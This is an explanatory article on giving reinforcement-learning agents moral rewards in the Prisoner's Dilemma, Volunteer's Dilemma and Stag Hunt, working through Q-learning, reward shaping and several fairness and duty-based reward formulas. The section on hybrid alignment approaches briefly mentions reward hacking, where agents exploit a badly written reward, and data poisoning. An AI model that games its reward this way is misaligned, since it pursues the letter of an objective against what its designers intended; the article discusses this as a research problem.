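# Moral preferences as intrinsic rewards for learning agents in social dilemmas

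## Social dilemmas, learning agents and internal rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more reward. The reward is the agent's only objective. When researchers train such agents to play a game, they usually use the game's own payoff as the reward, and the agents usually learn to act in their own interest.

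One proposed way to make learning agents behave morally is to change their reward while keeping the learning method the same. A designer writes a moral value, such as fairness or loyalty to someone who has cooperated, as a formula, and the agent learns by experience how to score well on it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for several ethical theories and had the resulting agents play one another in social dilemmas. In these games, all players do better if everyone cooperates, but each has a reason to act selfishly, either to gain more or for fear that others won't cooperate.

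### Three games

Two players, A and B, play each game without communicating, and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first.

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
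| Motive for defecting | greed and fear | greed | fear |

In a social dilemma, a player has a greedy motive to defect if defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating against someone who cooperates, and a fearful motive if defecting gives a higher payoff against someone who defects.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. Defection is therefore the dominant action, meaning it is best whatever the other player does in that round. But if both players defect, they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone.

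In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, someone has to do an unpleasant job. Each player would rather the other did it (5 against 4), but if nobody does, both get 1. A player facing a defector therefore does better to volunteer (2 against 1). The game involves greed but not fear, and the Stag Hunt reverses this. Two hunters who work together catch a stag, worth 5 each, and a hunter who deserts a loyal partner gets only 4. But a hunter left alone with the stag gets 1, so anyone who doubts their partner will hunt a hare instead.

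In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a moral reward has to outweigh the incentive to defect, which is present in every round. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the reward only has to help the players reach it.

### One step of learning

Tennant and colleagues had each pair of agents play 10,000 rounds of one game, and ran every pairing 100 times. Before each round, an agent observes the state, which is the two players' moves in the previous round. Two players with two possible moves each give four states, and the agent has two actions in each, so everything it learns fits into a table of eight numbers. Each number, called a Q-value, estimates the long-run reward if the agent takes a given action in a given state and acts as well as it can afterwards. The table determines the agent's policy, its mapping from states to actions.

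The method is tabular Q-learning. After every round the agent revises one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the new state. The learning rate α (0.01 in these experiments) sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ (0.90) makes later rewards count for less. With this discount, a reward of 3 in every round forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, and a reward of 2 in every round is worth 20.

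At the start of training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, every entry is zero. Suppose both players cooperated last round, and now the agent defects while the other player cooperates again. The agent's reward is 4, so the entry for "defect after mutual cooperation" rises from 0 to 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. If the agent had cooperated, the entry for cooperating would have risen to 0.03 instead. Much later, the entry for defecting might be 25, and the best entry in the state that follows might be 20. The new estimate is then 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so the entry falls slightly, to 24.97. Each update moves an entry one hundredth of the way toward the new estimate, so a move's value gradually comes to reflect its later consequences.

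The agent also needs to try actions it does not yet rate highly, so it acts at random some fraction of the time and otherwise picks the action with the larger entry. The random fraction started at 100 per cent and fell linearly to zero by the end of the run.

### Why selfish learners defect

That schedule helps explain why a selfish learner, an agent that learns from the game reward alone, ends up defecting. Early on, its opponent also chooses at random, so it cooperates about half the time, whatever the agent did before. Defecting then earns (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 on average and cooperating earns 2, so the agent learns to prefer defection in all four states. If the opponent is selfish too, it learns the same preference. By the time the random moves die away, both are defecting, and the agent continues to defect because defecting now earns 2 and cooperating earns 1.

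Repetition alone does not make this outcome inevitable. Against Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, permanent cooperation is worth 30 and permanent defection only 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so a selfish learner would do well to cooperate. But it can only discover this if its partner already answers defection with defection, and a partner still learning from scratch does not. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi argue in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) that the real return on an action depends partly on what the other agents learn from it, and that little of this appears in the stretch of experience the agent uses to assign values. In the 2023 experiments, the selfish learner settled on defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma against every type of opponent.

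### Intrinsic reward

The idea of giving an agent some other source of reward comes from psychology, where extrinsic motivation means doing something for a specific rewarding outcome and intrinsic motivation means doing it because it is enjoyable in itself, as in play. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) applied this distinction to learning machines in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning put the source of reward, the "critic", in the environment. Chentanez and colleagues pointed out that an animal's critic is inside its head, since even a pat on the back becomes rewarding only after the brain has processed it. They therefore divided the environment into an outer and an inner world and placed the critic in the inner one.

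Their demonstration used a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. The agent received an intrinsic reward whenever its model failed to predict a change in light or sound. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to something harder. It mastered the light switch early and later used that skill in learning to make the monkey cry out.

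That algorithm adds the intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one, so the r in the update is the sum of the two. Work on social preferences has often kept this form. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), for instance, a player's total reward is the game reward plus a term for its social preferences. Tennant and colleagues, in their main experiments, instead replaced the extrinsic reward with a moral one. Their moral agents update the same table by the same rule, but r is now the moral reward, and the game's payoffs count only if the moral formula uses them. If the formula is the sum of both players' payoffs, then in the example above defecting moves its entry to 0.05 and cooperating moves its entry to 0.06, which reverses the order of the two actions.

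"Intrinsic" is a somewhat loose term for these moral rewards. The playroom agent's curiosity fades as it learns, and it serves to build skills for later tasks. A moral reward in these experiments is a fixed formula written by a designer, and it keeps giving the same amount for as long as the game lasts. The update rule treats it like any other reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in a later paper that shares the 2004 title, wrote that how intrinsic motivation differs computationally from extrinsic remained "murky and controversial". Here the term means only that the agent computes the reward itself, from a preference someone has built in.

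### How this differs from reward shaping

Researchers have long added extra rewards to help agents learn, a practice called reward shaping. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses the term for any intrinsic reward that supplements the game reward in a social dilemma. In its older and stricter sense, shaping has nearly the opposite purpose, since it is meant to speed up learning without changing what counts as playing well. For example, an agent learning football that gets a reward only when someone scores will take a very long time to work out which of its thousands of moves mattered. Extra rewards along the way speed this up.

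Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that such hints must take. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. The best policy then stays the same, whatever potentials the designer picks.

The running example shows why. Suppose a designer tries to get a selfish learner to cooperate by giving the state "both cooperated" a potential of 10 and every other state 0. The players are in that state, the opponent is about to cooperate again, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent cooperates, it stays there and receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If it defects, it leaves and receives 0 − 10 = −10. But cooperating also keeps the agent in a state with potential 10, where shaping lowers the value of its future by 10,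 or 9 after discounting. Shaping therefore lowers the total value of cooperating by 1 + 9 = 10, the same as for defecting, so whichever action was better before is still better.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the corresponding result for games with any number of players. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by that state's potential, so the differences in value between actions stay the same, and the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner without shaping makes the same updates throughout as a shaped learner if its table starts from values based on the potentials.

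Other added rewards can change which policies are optimal, and *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automating shaping for groups of agents, describes shaping as risky for this reason. A moral reward is meant to make such a change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer objects to a selfish learner's best policy, so a reward that preserved it would be useless.

Giving up the potential-based form does not guarantee that behaviour will change. Lu and colleagues proved only that any other form of added reward may change the equilibria of some game, and whether they change in a given dilemma depends on the payoffs and the formula. The designer also loses protection against mistakes, which with a potential would only waste some training time. A badly chosen moral formula gives the agent a different goal, which it will learn to pursue as competently as it would have pursued the right one.

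### Between written rules and inferred values

The manifesto *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023, revised 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why one would teach agents morality through rewards instead of simply forbidding bad actions. It arranges existing methods along a line from top-down to bottom-up.

In the most top-down approaches, designers write explicit rules or constraints, often in formal logic. Anyone can read such rules, and a regulator can check behaviour against them. But it is hard to write rules that cover every situation. To apply Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, for example, designers would have to define harm for any situation the robot might encounter. Rules can also conflict, as in one of Asimov's stories, where a robot comes closer to breaking one law or another whichever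 way it moves, so it stays put and leaves its human colleagues in danger.

In fully bottom-up approaches, agents learn values without anyone stating a principle. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they preferred. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. These methods can pick up values that people hold but cannot put into words. For example, developers have used human rankings to make language models less toxic without defining toxicity. But the manifesto lists many drawbacks. Learning takes a lot of experience and comes without guarantees, agents may score well in ways nobody intended (reward hacking), adversaries may poison the data, and the people doing the ranking disagree with one another.

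The authors favour a hybrid: state the principle in advance, as a reward, and let the agent learn what acting on it requires among other agents whose behaviour may change. They put intrinsic moral rewards near the middle of the line. Closer to the top-down end they place a "normative supervisor" that removes forbidden options before a learning agent chooses. Closer to the bottom-up end is Constitutional AI, in which language models prompted with written principles judge the outputs of the model in training. (Their own 2023 experiments had presented the moral-reward method as bottom-up. "Hybrid" seems the better label, since the agent learns its behaviour but not its values.)

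The case is persuasive in at least one respect, because a one-line reward formula is far easier to inspect than whatever a network has absorbed from thousands of human rankings. It is less clear that the hybrid avoids the problems of the two approaches it combines. Tennant and colleagues claim that an explicit moral reward can reduce reward hacking, but a handwritten formula can also be wrong, and an agent will exploit the error just the same. The hybrid may also only postpone the coverage problem. A penalty for "defecting against a cooperator" is easy to compute in a game whose two moves are labelled "cooperate" and "defect". Outside such games, someone must decide which actions deserve which label, which seems a lot like defining harm. The manifesto also sets aside the question of whose values to use, and treats the values as interchangeable parts that the system's user supplies.

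### Payoffs or rules

Tennant and colleagues find that researchers studying social dilemmas have built moral preferences into rewards in two ways. Payoff-based moral rewards are a function of the payoffs of the agent and the other players. Rule-based moral rewards depend on what the players did, regardless of the resulting payoffs.

The split roughly follows an old one in moral philosophy. In consequentialist ethics, outcomes make an act right or wrong, and utilitarianism, the best-known version, calls for the greatest total welfare. In norm-based or deontological ethics, an act is right if it conforms to a duty or norm, whatever its outcome. Virtue ethics starts from the character traits of the person acting, such as fairness or kindness, and fits on neither side. A preference for equal outcomes depends on both players' payoffs, while a preference for being kind can be a simple reward for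 cooperating. Tennant and colleagues therefore built one virtue agent of each kind and a third that mixes the two.

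## Moral rewards computed from both players' payoffs

A payoff-based moral reward turns one payoff table into another. Applying the moral formula to the agent's payoff p and the other player's payoff q in each of the four outcomes gives the game that the agent is in effect playing. From the new table, one can work out which move the reward favours against a cooperator and against a defector in a single round. This takes only arithmetic, but it doesn't establish what agents will learn over thousands of rounds.

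### Adding the payoffs

Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs, p + q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. Cooperating adds one point to the agent's reward whatever the other player does, so it becomes the dominant action and the dilemma disappears. The same happens in the other two games, where the sums are 8, 7 and 2 (Volunteer's Dilemma) and 10, 5 and 4 (Stag Hunt).

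This success is partly due to how researchers choose their games. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) count a game as a social dilemma only if a player who switches to cooperating always raises the group's welfare, which they measure by the same sum of payoffs. A utilitarian agent will therefore always prefer to cooperate in such a game. But if exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gave a payoff of 6 instead of 4, the total would be 7, one more than under mutual cooperation, and a utilitarian agent facing a cooperator would defect.

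A sum also doesn't depend on how the payoffs are divided. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give the example of a healthy person who could donate a kidney to a stranger. Total welfare rises, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses, but one person makes the whole sacrifice. Something similar happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with the original payoffs. The utilitarian agent gets a reward of 5 whether it exploits the other player or is exploited. If it meets someone who always defects, it prefers 1 for itself and 4 for the defector to 2 each, which would total only 4.

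Designers can also give the other player's payoff, q, less weight than the agent's own payoff, p, with a reward of p + wq. The agent is selfish when w is 0 and becomes the utilitarian agent when w is 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting always lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. This changes the agent's reward by 2w − 1, so cooperation is dominant when w is greater than 1/2.

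The threshold is the same in the other two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the obstacle to cooperation is greed, because against a cooperator the agent earns 4 + 4w by cooperating and 5 + 2w by defecting. Against a defector, it cooperates at any weight. In the Stag Hunt, the obstacle is fear, because against a defector the agent earns 1 + 4w by cooperating and 2 + 2w by defecting. Against a cooperator, it cooperates at any weight.

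### How much concern for others a game requires

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turned this kind of threshold into a measure of games. They add to each player's payoff a fraction α of the total payoff of all players:

$$r_i = p_i + \alpha\,(p_1 + \dots + p_n)$$

The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some Nash equilibrium is also a social optimum, an outcome with the highest possible total. (The name is a little confusing, since it describes the game and not the characters of the players. A high level means that players need a lot of concern for the group before they will cooperate.)

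To find the level, Apt and Schäfer consider each way a player could profit by leaving the social optimum and divide the player's gain by the group's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 4 − 3 = 1 and the total falls by 6 − 5 = 1, so the level α is 1. α differs from w because it also multiplies the player's own payoff, but α / (1 + α) converts it to w and again gives 1/2. The level is also 1 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, but it is 0 in the Stag Hunt because nobody gains by leaving mutual cooperation.

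The level depends on things like the number of players, but adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change it. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives 2 to each of the others. With two players the level is 1, and with ten it is only 1/17, because the same sacrifice benefits nine people. In a public goods game, the level rises with the number of players. If players pay into a pot, and the organiser multiplies the money by 1.5 and shares it out equally, the level is 0.5 with two players and 1.7 with ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of what they put in.

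In some games the level is infinite, as in a version of the tragedy of the commons where each player takes a fraction of a shared resource, and each unit is worth less the more the players take in total. The group does best if the players together take half. Suppose two players take a quarter each, and one of them goes up to 0.26. That player gains 0.0024 and the other loses 0.0025, so the group loses 0.0001, and the player's gain is 24 times the group's loss. If the player goes up to only 0.251, the ratio is 249, and it keeps growing as the excess shrinks. For any w below 1, some small excess therefore still increases the agent's reward, and only a fully utilitarian agent would stay at a quarter. A moderate concern for others is enough in a game with two possible moves, but that may be mainly because players there can't deviate by a small amount.

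The Stag Hunt has a level of 0 even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so hunters who distrust each other can still both end up with hares. This is a limitation of the measure, which requires only that some equilibrium be the best outcome for the group. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring this of every equilibrium, but the level would then often be infinite. For example, suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can raise the total by switching alone, so neither has a reason to switch, however much they care about the total.

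Willis and colleagues set the stricter condition that cooperation must be dominant. They imagine players contracting to keep a share of their own reward and give the rest away, and calculate the largest share players can keep with the dilemma still resolved. That share is 2/3 for all three games with the payoffs used here, which corresponds to a w of 1/2, so the Stag Hunt is as hard as the other two on this measure. For games too complicated to solve on paper, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) proposes estimating the share by training agents.

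The contract gives two players the same incentives as a weighted moral reward, but they actually hand over part of their payoffs. Willis and colleagues prefer this because a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt an intrinsic concern for others, but may have good reason to sign a contract that leaves everyone better off. This objection to moral rewards has little force when one designer controls all the agents, but much more when competing owners each choose their own agent's reward.

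### Rewarding equality

Tennant and colleagues reward their equality agent with

$$r = 1 - \frac{|p - q|}{p + q}$$

which they describe as a two-player variation on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The reward is 1 whenever the payoffs match. If one player exploits the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for the exploiter and for the victim.

The equality agent is therefore rewarded for doing whatever the other player does. It will cooperate with a cooperator, which a selfish learner won't, but it will also defect against a defector. Mutual defection earns it the same reward as mutual cooperation, because payoffs of 2 each are as equal as payoffs of 3 each.

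In the Volunteer's Dilemma, this moral reward can lead to worse outcomes than selfishness. A selfish player volunteers when the other won't. An equality agent gets 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, for volunteering alone and 1 if neither player volunteers. It therefore prefers payoffs of 1 and 1 to payoffs of 2 and 5, although both players are worse off. This illustrates the levelling-down objection in philosophy, which is that if only equality matters, making everyone poorer can count as an improvement.

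The equality reward also changes when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 to each payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not change a selfish or utilitarian agent's choices, but it raises the equality agent's reward for exploitation from 0.4 to 1 − 3/25 = 0.88. The equality agent still prefers to match the other player, but by a much smaller margin, which could matter if a designer combines this reward with another.

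### Disliking inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a less single-minded preference in 1999. Their inequity-averse player cares about its own payoff, but loses something if the other player has more and something if the other player has less:

$$r = p - a\,\max(q - p,\,0) - b\,\max(p - q,\,0)$$

Here a is the dislike of having less and b the dislike of having more.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's reward is 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, as before. If it exploits a cooperator, it ends up 3 points ahead, so its reward is 4 − 3b. It therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if b is above 1/3. Against a defector, its reward is 1 − 3a for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it defects for any a of zero or more. Cooperating would lower its own payoff and make the outcome less equal.

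With b above 1/3, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a kind of Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and unlike the equality agent, the inequity-averse agent prefers mutual cooperation. It should cooperate only if it thinks the other player is likely enough to do the same. For a = 1 and b = 1/2, cooperating earns 3 if the other player cooperates and −2 otherwise, while defecting earns 2.5 or 2, so the agent should cooperate only if the probability that the other player cooperates is above 8/9. This threshold is higher the more the agent minds being behind. In the original Stag Hunt, a selfish hunter needs a probability above 1/2.

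In the Volunteer's Dilemma, b above 1/3 again stops the agent from exploiting a volunteer. But if a is also above 1/3, the agent won't volunteer alone, because 2 − 3a is then less than 1. So an agent with a large penalty for being behind can end up in the same bad outcome as the equality agent.

### Protecting the worse-off player

John Rawls, a political philosopher, asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. His answer included a concern for those who are worst off. In their survey of possible moral rewards, Tennant and colleagues suggest that an agent could follow this idea by taking the lowest payoff of any player as its reward. (Rawls was writing about the institutions of a whole society, so a single move in a matrix game is some distance from what he had in mind.)

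In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lower of the two payoffs is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploitation in either direction and 2 for mutual defection. The agent cooperates with a cooperator (3 against 1) and defects against a defector (2 against 1), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are again both stable. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, cooperation is dominant. The worse-off player gets 2 if one person volunteers and 1 if nobody does, so this agent volunteers when the other player doesn't, while the equality agent holds back.

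Willis and colleagues noticed that if the minimum payoff is the measure of the group's welfare, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt no longer meet their definition of a social dilemma. Cooperating with a defector lowers the group's welfare by this measure, so defecting against a defector is the right action under this reward.

### Removing the dilemma or changing it

The table shows the four rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a = 1 and b = 1/2 for inequity aversion. The agent does better by cooperating when the probability that the other player cooperates is above the value in the last row.

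| | Sum | Equality | Inequity aversion | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 5 | 0.4 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both defect | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Best reply to a cooperator | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Best reply to a defector | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Probability needed | None | 1/2 | 8/9 | 1/3 |

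All four rewards remove the temptation to exploit a cooperator, but only the sum gives the agent a reason to cooperate with a defector. The sum therefore removes the dilemma, while the other three turn it into a coordination problem. Two agents with one of these three rewards can both defect forever, because neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the reward doesn't give them a way to reach the better outcome together.

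The starting point of learning then matters a good deal, and three rewards that all sound like fairness have different effects from the first rounds. Against an untrained partner, which still chooses at random, the minimum-payoff agent averages a reward of 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting, so its early experience favours cooperation. The inequity-averse agent averages 0.5 for cooperating and 2.25 for defecting, which favours defection. The equality agent averages 0.7 for both, which favours neither.

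But if the other player is selfish and always defects, the three fairness rewards lead the agent to defect too. The utilitarian agent keeps cooperating and is exploited, because its reward makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

Xu and colleagues look for a compromise between total welfare and fairness. They replace payoffs with their logarithms, so that the agent's reward is log p + w log q. With equal weights, this amounts to ranking outcomes by the product of the payoffs, which favours a balanced pair over an unbalanced one with the same sum. According to their formula, mutual cooperation is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma if w is at least

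$$\frac{\log 4 - \log 3}{\log 3 - \log 1} \approx 0.26$$

which is about half the weight that the plain payoffs require. The reason is that exploitation raises one payoff by a third but cuts the other by two thirds, and logarithms measure proportional changes.

However, this formula covers only the temptation to leave mutual cooperation. Against a defector, cooperating gives the agent 1 and the defector 4, while defecting gives both players 2. The product is 4 either way, so even at a weight of 1 the agent has no reason to prefer cooperating, and at any lower weight it defects. The compromise makes mutual cooperation easier to sustain, but in this game it still leaves a coordination problem.

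### From explaining people to training agents

Economists developed several of these functions to explain why some people in laboratory games give up money for strangers they will never meet or hear from again. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) traces formal explanations back to 1994, when John Ledyard observed that such behaviour makes sense if people care about the others' total payoff as well as their own. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion followed in 1999. A year later, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed that people dislike being far from an equal share. In 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published a more general function that, depending on its parameters, describes people who are competitive, inequity-averse or concerned with total welfare.

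Computer scientists had taken up the idea of giving machines such preferences by 1999, when Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell wrote about agents with moral sentiments. Economists fit a and b to what people do, and a poor fit counts against the theory, whereas a designer chooses a and b, and the agent learns to act accordingly whether or not any person has such preferences.

These functions don't fully describe how people choose. Capraro and Perc review experiments in which people treat identical payoffs differently. One used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing. In 2003, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that responders were more likely to accept a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves when the proposer's only alternative had been 10 and 0 than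 when it had been 5 and 5. Accepting and rejecting led to the same payoffs in both cases, so no function of those payoffs can explain why people would accept in one case and reject in the other.

Lying presents a similar problem. In some experiments, a false statement would have earned the speaker and the listener the same extra amount. Every payoff-based preference that Capraro and Perc discuss predicts that everyone would lie, but a substantial share of people told the truth. Wording can also affect choices, as in another ultimatum experiment where responders turned down more offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff".

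Capraro and Perc conclude that people also care about following their own view of what is right. They propose a utility with two parts:

$$u_i(a) = v_i(\pi_i(a)) + \mu_i P_i(a)$$

In this formula, a is an action, not the dislike of having less. The first term is the value of the money the person receives, P is how right the person thinks the action is, and μ is how much they care about that. However, Capraro and Perc themselves cite work suggesting that a preference for efficiency, rather than personal norms, explains most of the risky cooperation in the Stag Hunt.

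People's failure to be utilitarians doesn't show that machines shouldn't be, so a designer can still reasonably want a utilitarian agent. It is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes that a payoff-based reward will reproduce ordinary human morality. An agent that receives the sum, the minimum or any other function of the payoffs gets the same reward for a lie as for the truth if the payoffs are the same. To make it treat the two differently, the designer has to reward the action itself.

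## Moral rewards that follow a rule about past actions

Tennant and colleagues built two agents with rule-based moral rewards, one around a duty and one around a virtue.

### A penalty and a bonus

The deontological agent loses ξ whenever it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if it defects in round } t \text{ and the other cooperated in round } t-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

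The kindness agent gains ξ whenever it cooperates, whoever it is playing:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \xi & \text{if it cooperates in round } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The kindness agent needs to know only its own move to compute its reward, while the deontological agent also needs to know the other player's last move. Neither needs to know any payoffs. This is a practical advantage over the utilitarian agent because, as Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, agents outside the laboratory often can't observe what others receive.

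These agents also don't adapt when payoffs change, because their rewards don't depend on payoffs. A utilitarian agent would start to exploit cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the payoff for doing so rose from 4 to 6, but the deontological and kindness agents would go on cooperating with them. They would do the same in a game where cooperating hurt both players, as long as the harmful move was labelled "cooperate".

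Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5, close to the largest payoff in any of their games. Any positive number would have produced the same behaviour in these experiments, because the moral reward replaces the game reward, so doubling ξ doubles every entry in the agent's table. The size of ξ matters when a designer adds the penalty to the game reward rather than replacing it.

With a discount factor of 0.9, long training brings the two agents' tables close to these values:

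| Other player's last move | Deontological, cooperate | Deontological, defect | Kindness, cooperate | Kindness, defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | −5 | 50 | 45 |
| Defected | 0 | 0 | 50 | 45 |

The kindness agent gets a reward of 5 each round it cooperates, so always cooperating has a discounted value of 50. If it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 0 now and a discounted 0.9 × 50 = 45 from later rounds. This difference of 5 is the same whatever the other player did, so the agent learns to cooperate unconditionally.

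Both rewards are also easy to learn from. In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues replaced their usual exploration schedule, which starts with entirely random play, with a constant 5 per cent of random moves, and paired agents of the same type in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs of utilitarian agents then reached each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of runs, while pairs of deontological agents and pairs of kindness agents still learned to cooperate. The likely reason is that a utilitarian agent's rewards are all positive, so whichever move it tries first looks better than the untried one, and it rarely tries the other. A deontological agent that defects against a cooperator immediately learns a negative value for defecting, which makes cooperating look better.

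### No preference after a defection

In the deontological agent's table, both values are 0 in the row where the other player has just defected. The agent therefore gets the same moral reward whether it forgives by cooperating or retaliates by defecting.

The later consequences of the two moves don't break the tie, even though Q-values include future rewards. All eight entries start at 0, and the agent never receives a positive reward. The first time it defects against a cooperator, that entry falls to 0.01 × (−5) = −0.05. Cooperating is still worth 0 in every state, so the best entry in the next state is always 0. Every update after the other player defects therefore moves an entry from 0 towards 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. Only the two entries for defecting after the other player cooperated ever change (there are two because the state also includes the agent's own last move). The other six stay at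 exactly 0, however long the training lasts.

As a result, several different policies earn a perfect score. The agent must cooperate after its opponent cooperates, but it can cooperate or defect in the two states that follow an opponent's defection, so four deterministic policies qualify. One always cooperates, and another matches Tit for Tat after the first move. Against a player who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the unconditional cooperator gets a payoff of 1 in every round and Tit for Tat gets 2 from the second round on, but both earn the same moral reward.

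The agent's action then depends on how the program chooses between equal entries, an implementation detail unrelated to ethics. Suppose two deontological agents have both just defected. If the program always picks defection in a tie, they will defect forever. If it always picks cooperation, they will cooperate from the next round. If it picks at random, they will take 8/3 rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation and then stay there, because defecting would now bring a penalty.

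The experiments don't settle which tie-breaking rule the program used. Against a fixed opponent that always defects, Tennant and colleagues report mutual defection in half the runs, and explain that the reward allows the agent to "play randomly against a defector". That suggests random tie-breaking. Yet in their main results, a selfish learner that has settled on defection exploits the deontological agent in every run, as one would expect if the program resolved ties in favor of cooperation. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The program may have handled ties differently in the two sets of experiments, but this is only an inference from the results.

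A designer who cares how the agent treats defectors can specify this in the reward. A small extra penalty for defecting against a defector would make the agent forgiving. A penalty for cooperating with a defector would make Tit for Tat the only policy that is never penalized, although two such agents could get stuck in mutual defection. Tennant and colleagues do not study norms that require punishing defectors, which they leave to future work.

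### Where the duty comes from

Tennant and colleagues took the deontological agent's norm, conditional cooperation, from *Social norms and human cooperation*, a 2004 article by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher. Someone who follows this norm cooperates if others do. Eccles and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people behave this way in public goods games, and describe reciprocity more generally as a norm that many societies share.

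A conditional norm can be interpreted in different ways when its condition fails. Other people's defection might oblige a person to defect in return, or it might merely excuse them if they do. The deontological reward fits the weaker reading, since an excuse is a permission, and a reward of 0 for both moves is a reasonable way to represent a permission. On this reading, the tie is not a mistake in the formula. But people who have an excuse still decide whether to use it, usually for other reasons, while this agent has no other reward on which to base the choice.

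It also makes the agent less reciprocal than it first appears. Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments made Tit for Tat famous, attributed the strategy's success to its being nice (it starts by cooperating), clear (others can easily understand it), provocable (it retaliates) and forgiving (it cooperates again once the other player does). The deontological reward guarantees only forgiveness. It penalises an agent for holding a grudge against a player who has returned to cooperation, but not for failing to retaliate.

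### Telling punishment from aggression

Suppose A and B are deontological agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one history, A defects in round 1 while B cooperates. In round 2, A cooperates, as it should, and B defects in return. In a second history, both cooperate in round 1, and in round 2 A cooperates again but B defects without provocation.

A is in the same state in round 3 of both histories, because in each it cooperated in round 2 and B defected. But in the first history B was punishing A for its move in round 1, while in the second B was the aggressor. A can't tell these apart because the state includes only the previous round's moves. The reward also depends only on that round, so A may defect without penalty in both cases. If A defects in the first history, it is retaliating against a retaliation it provoked.

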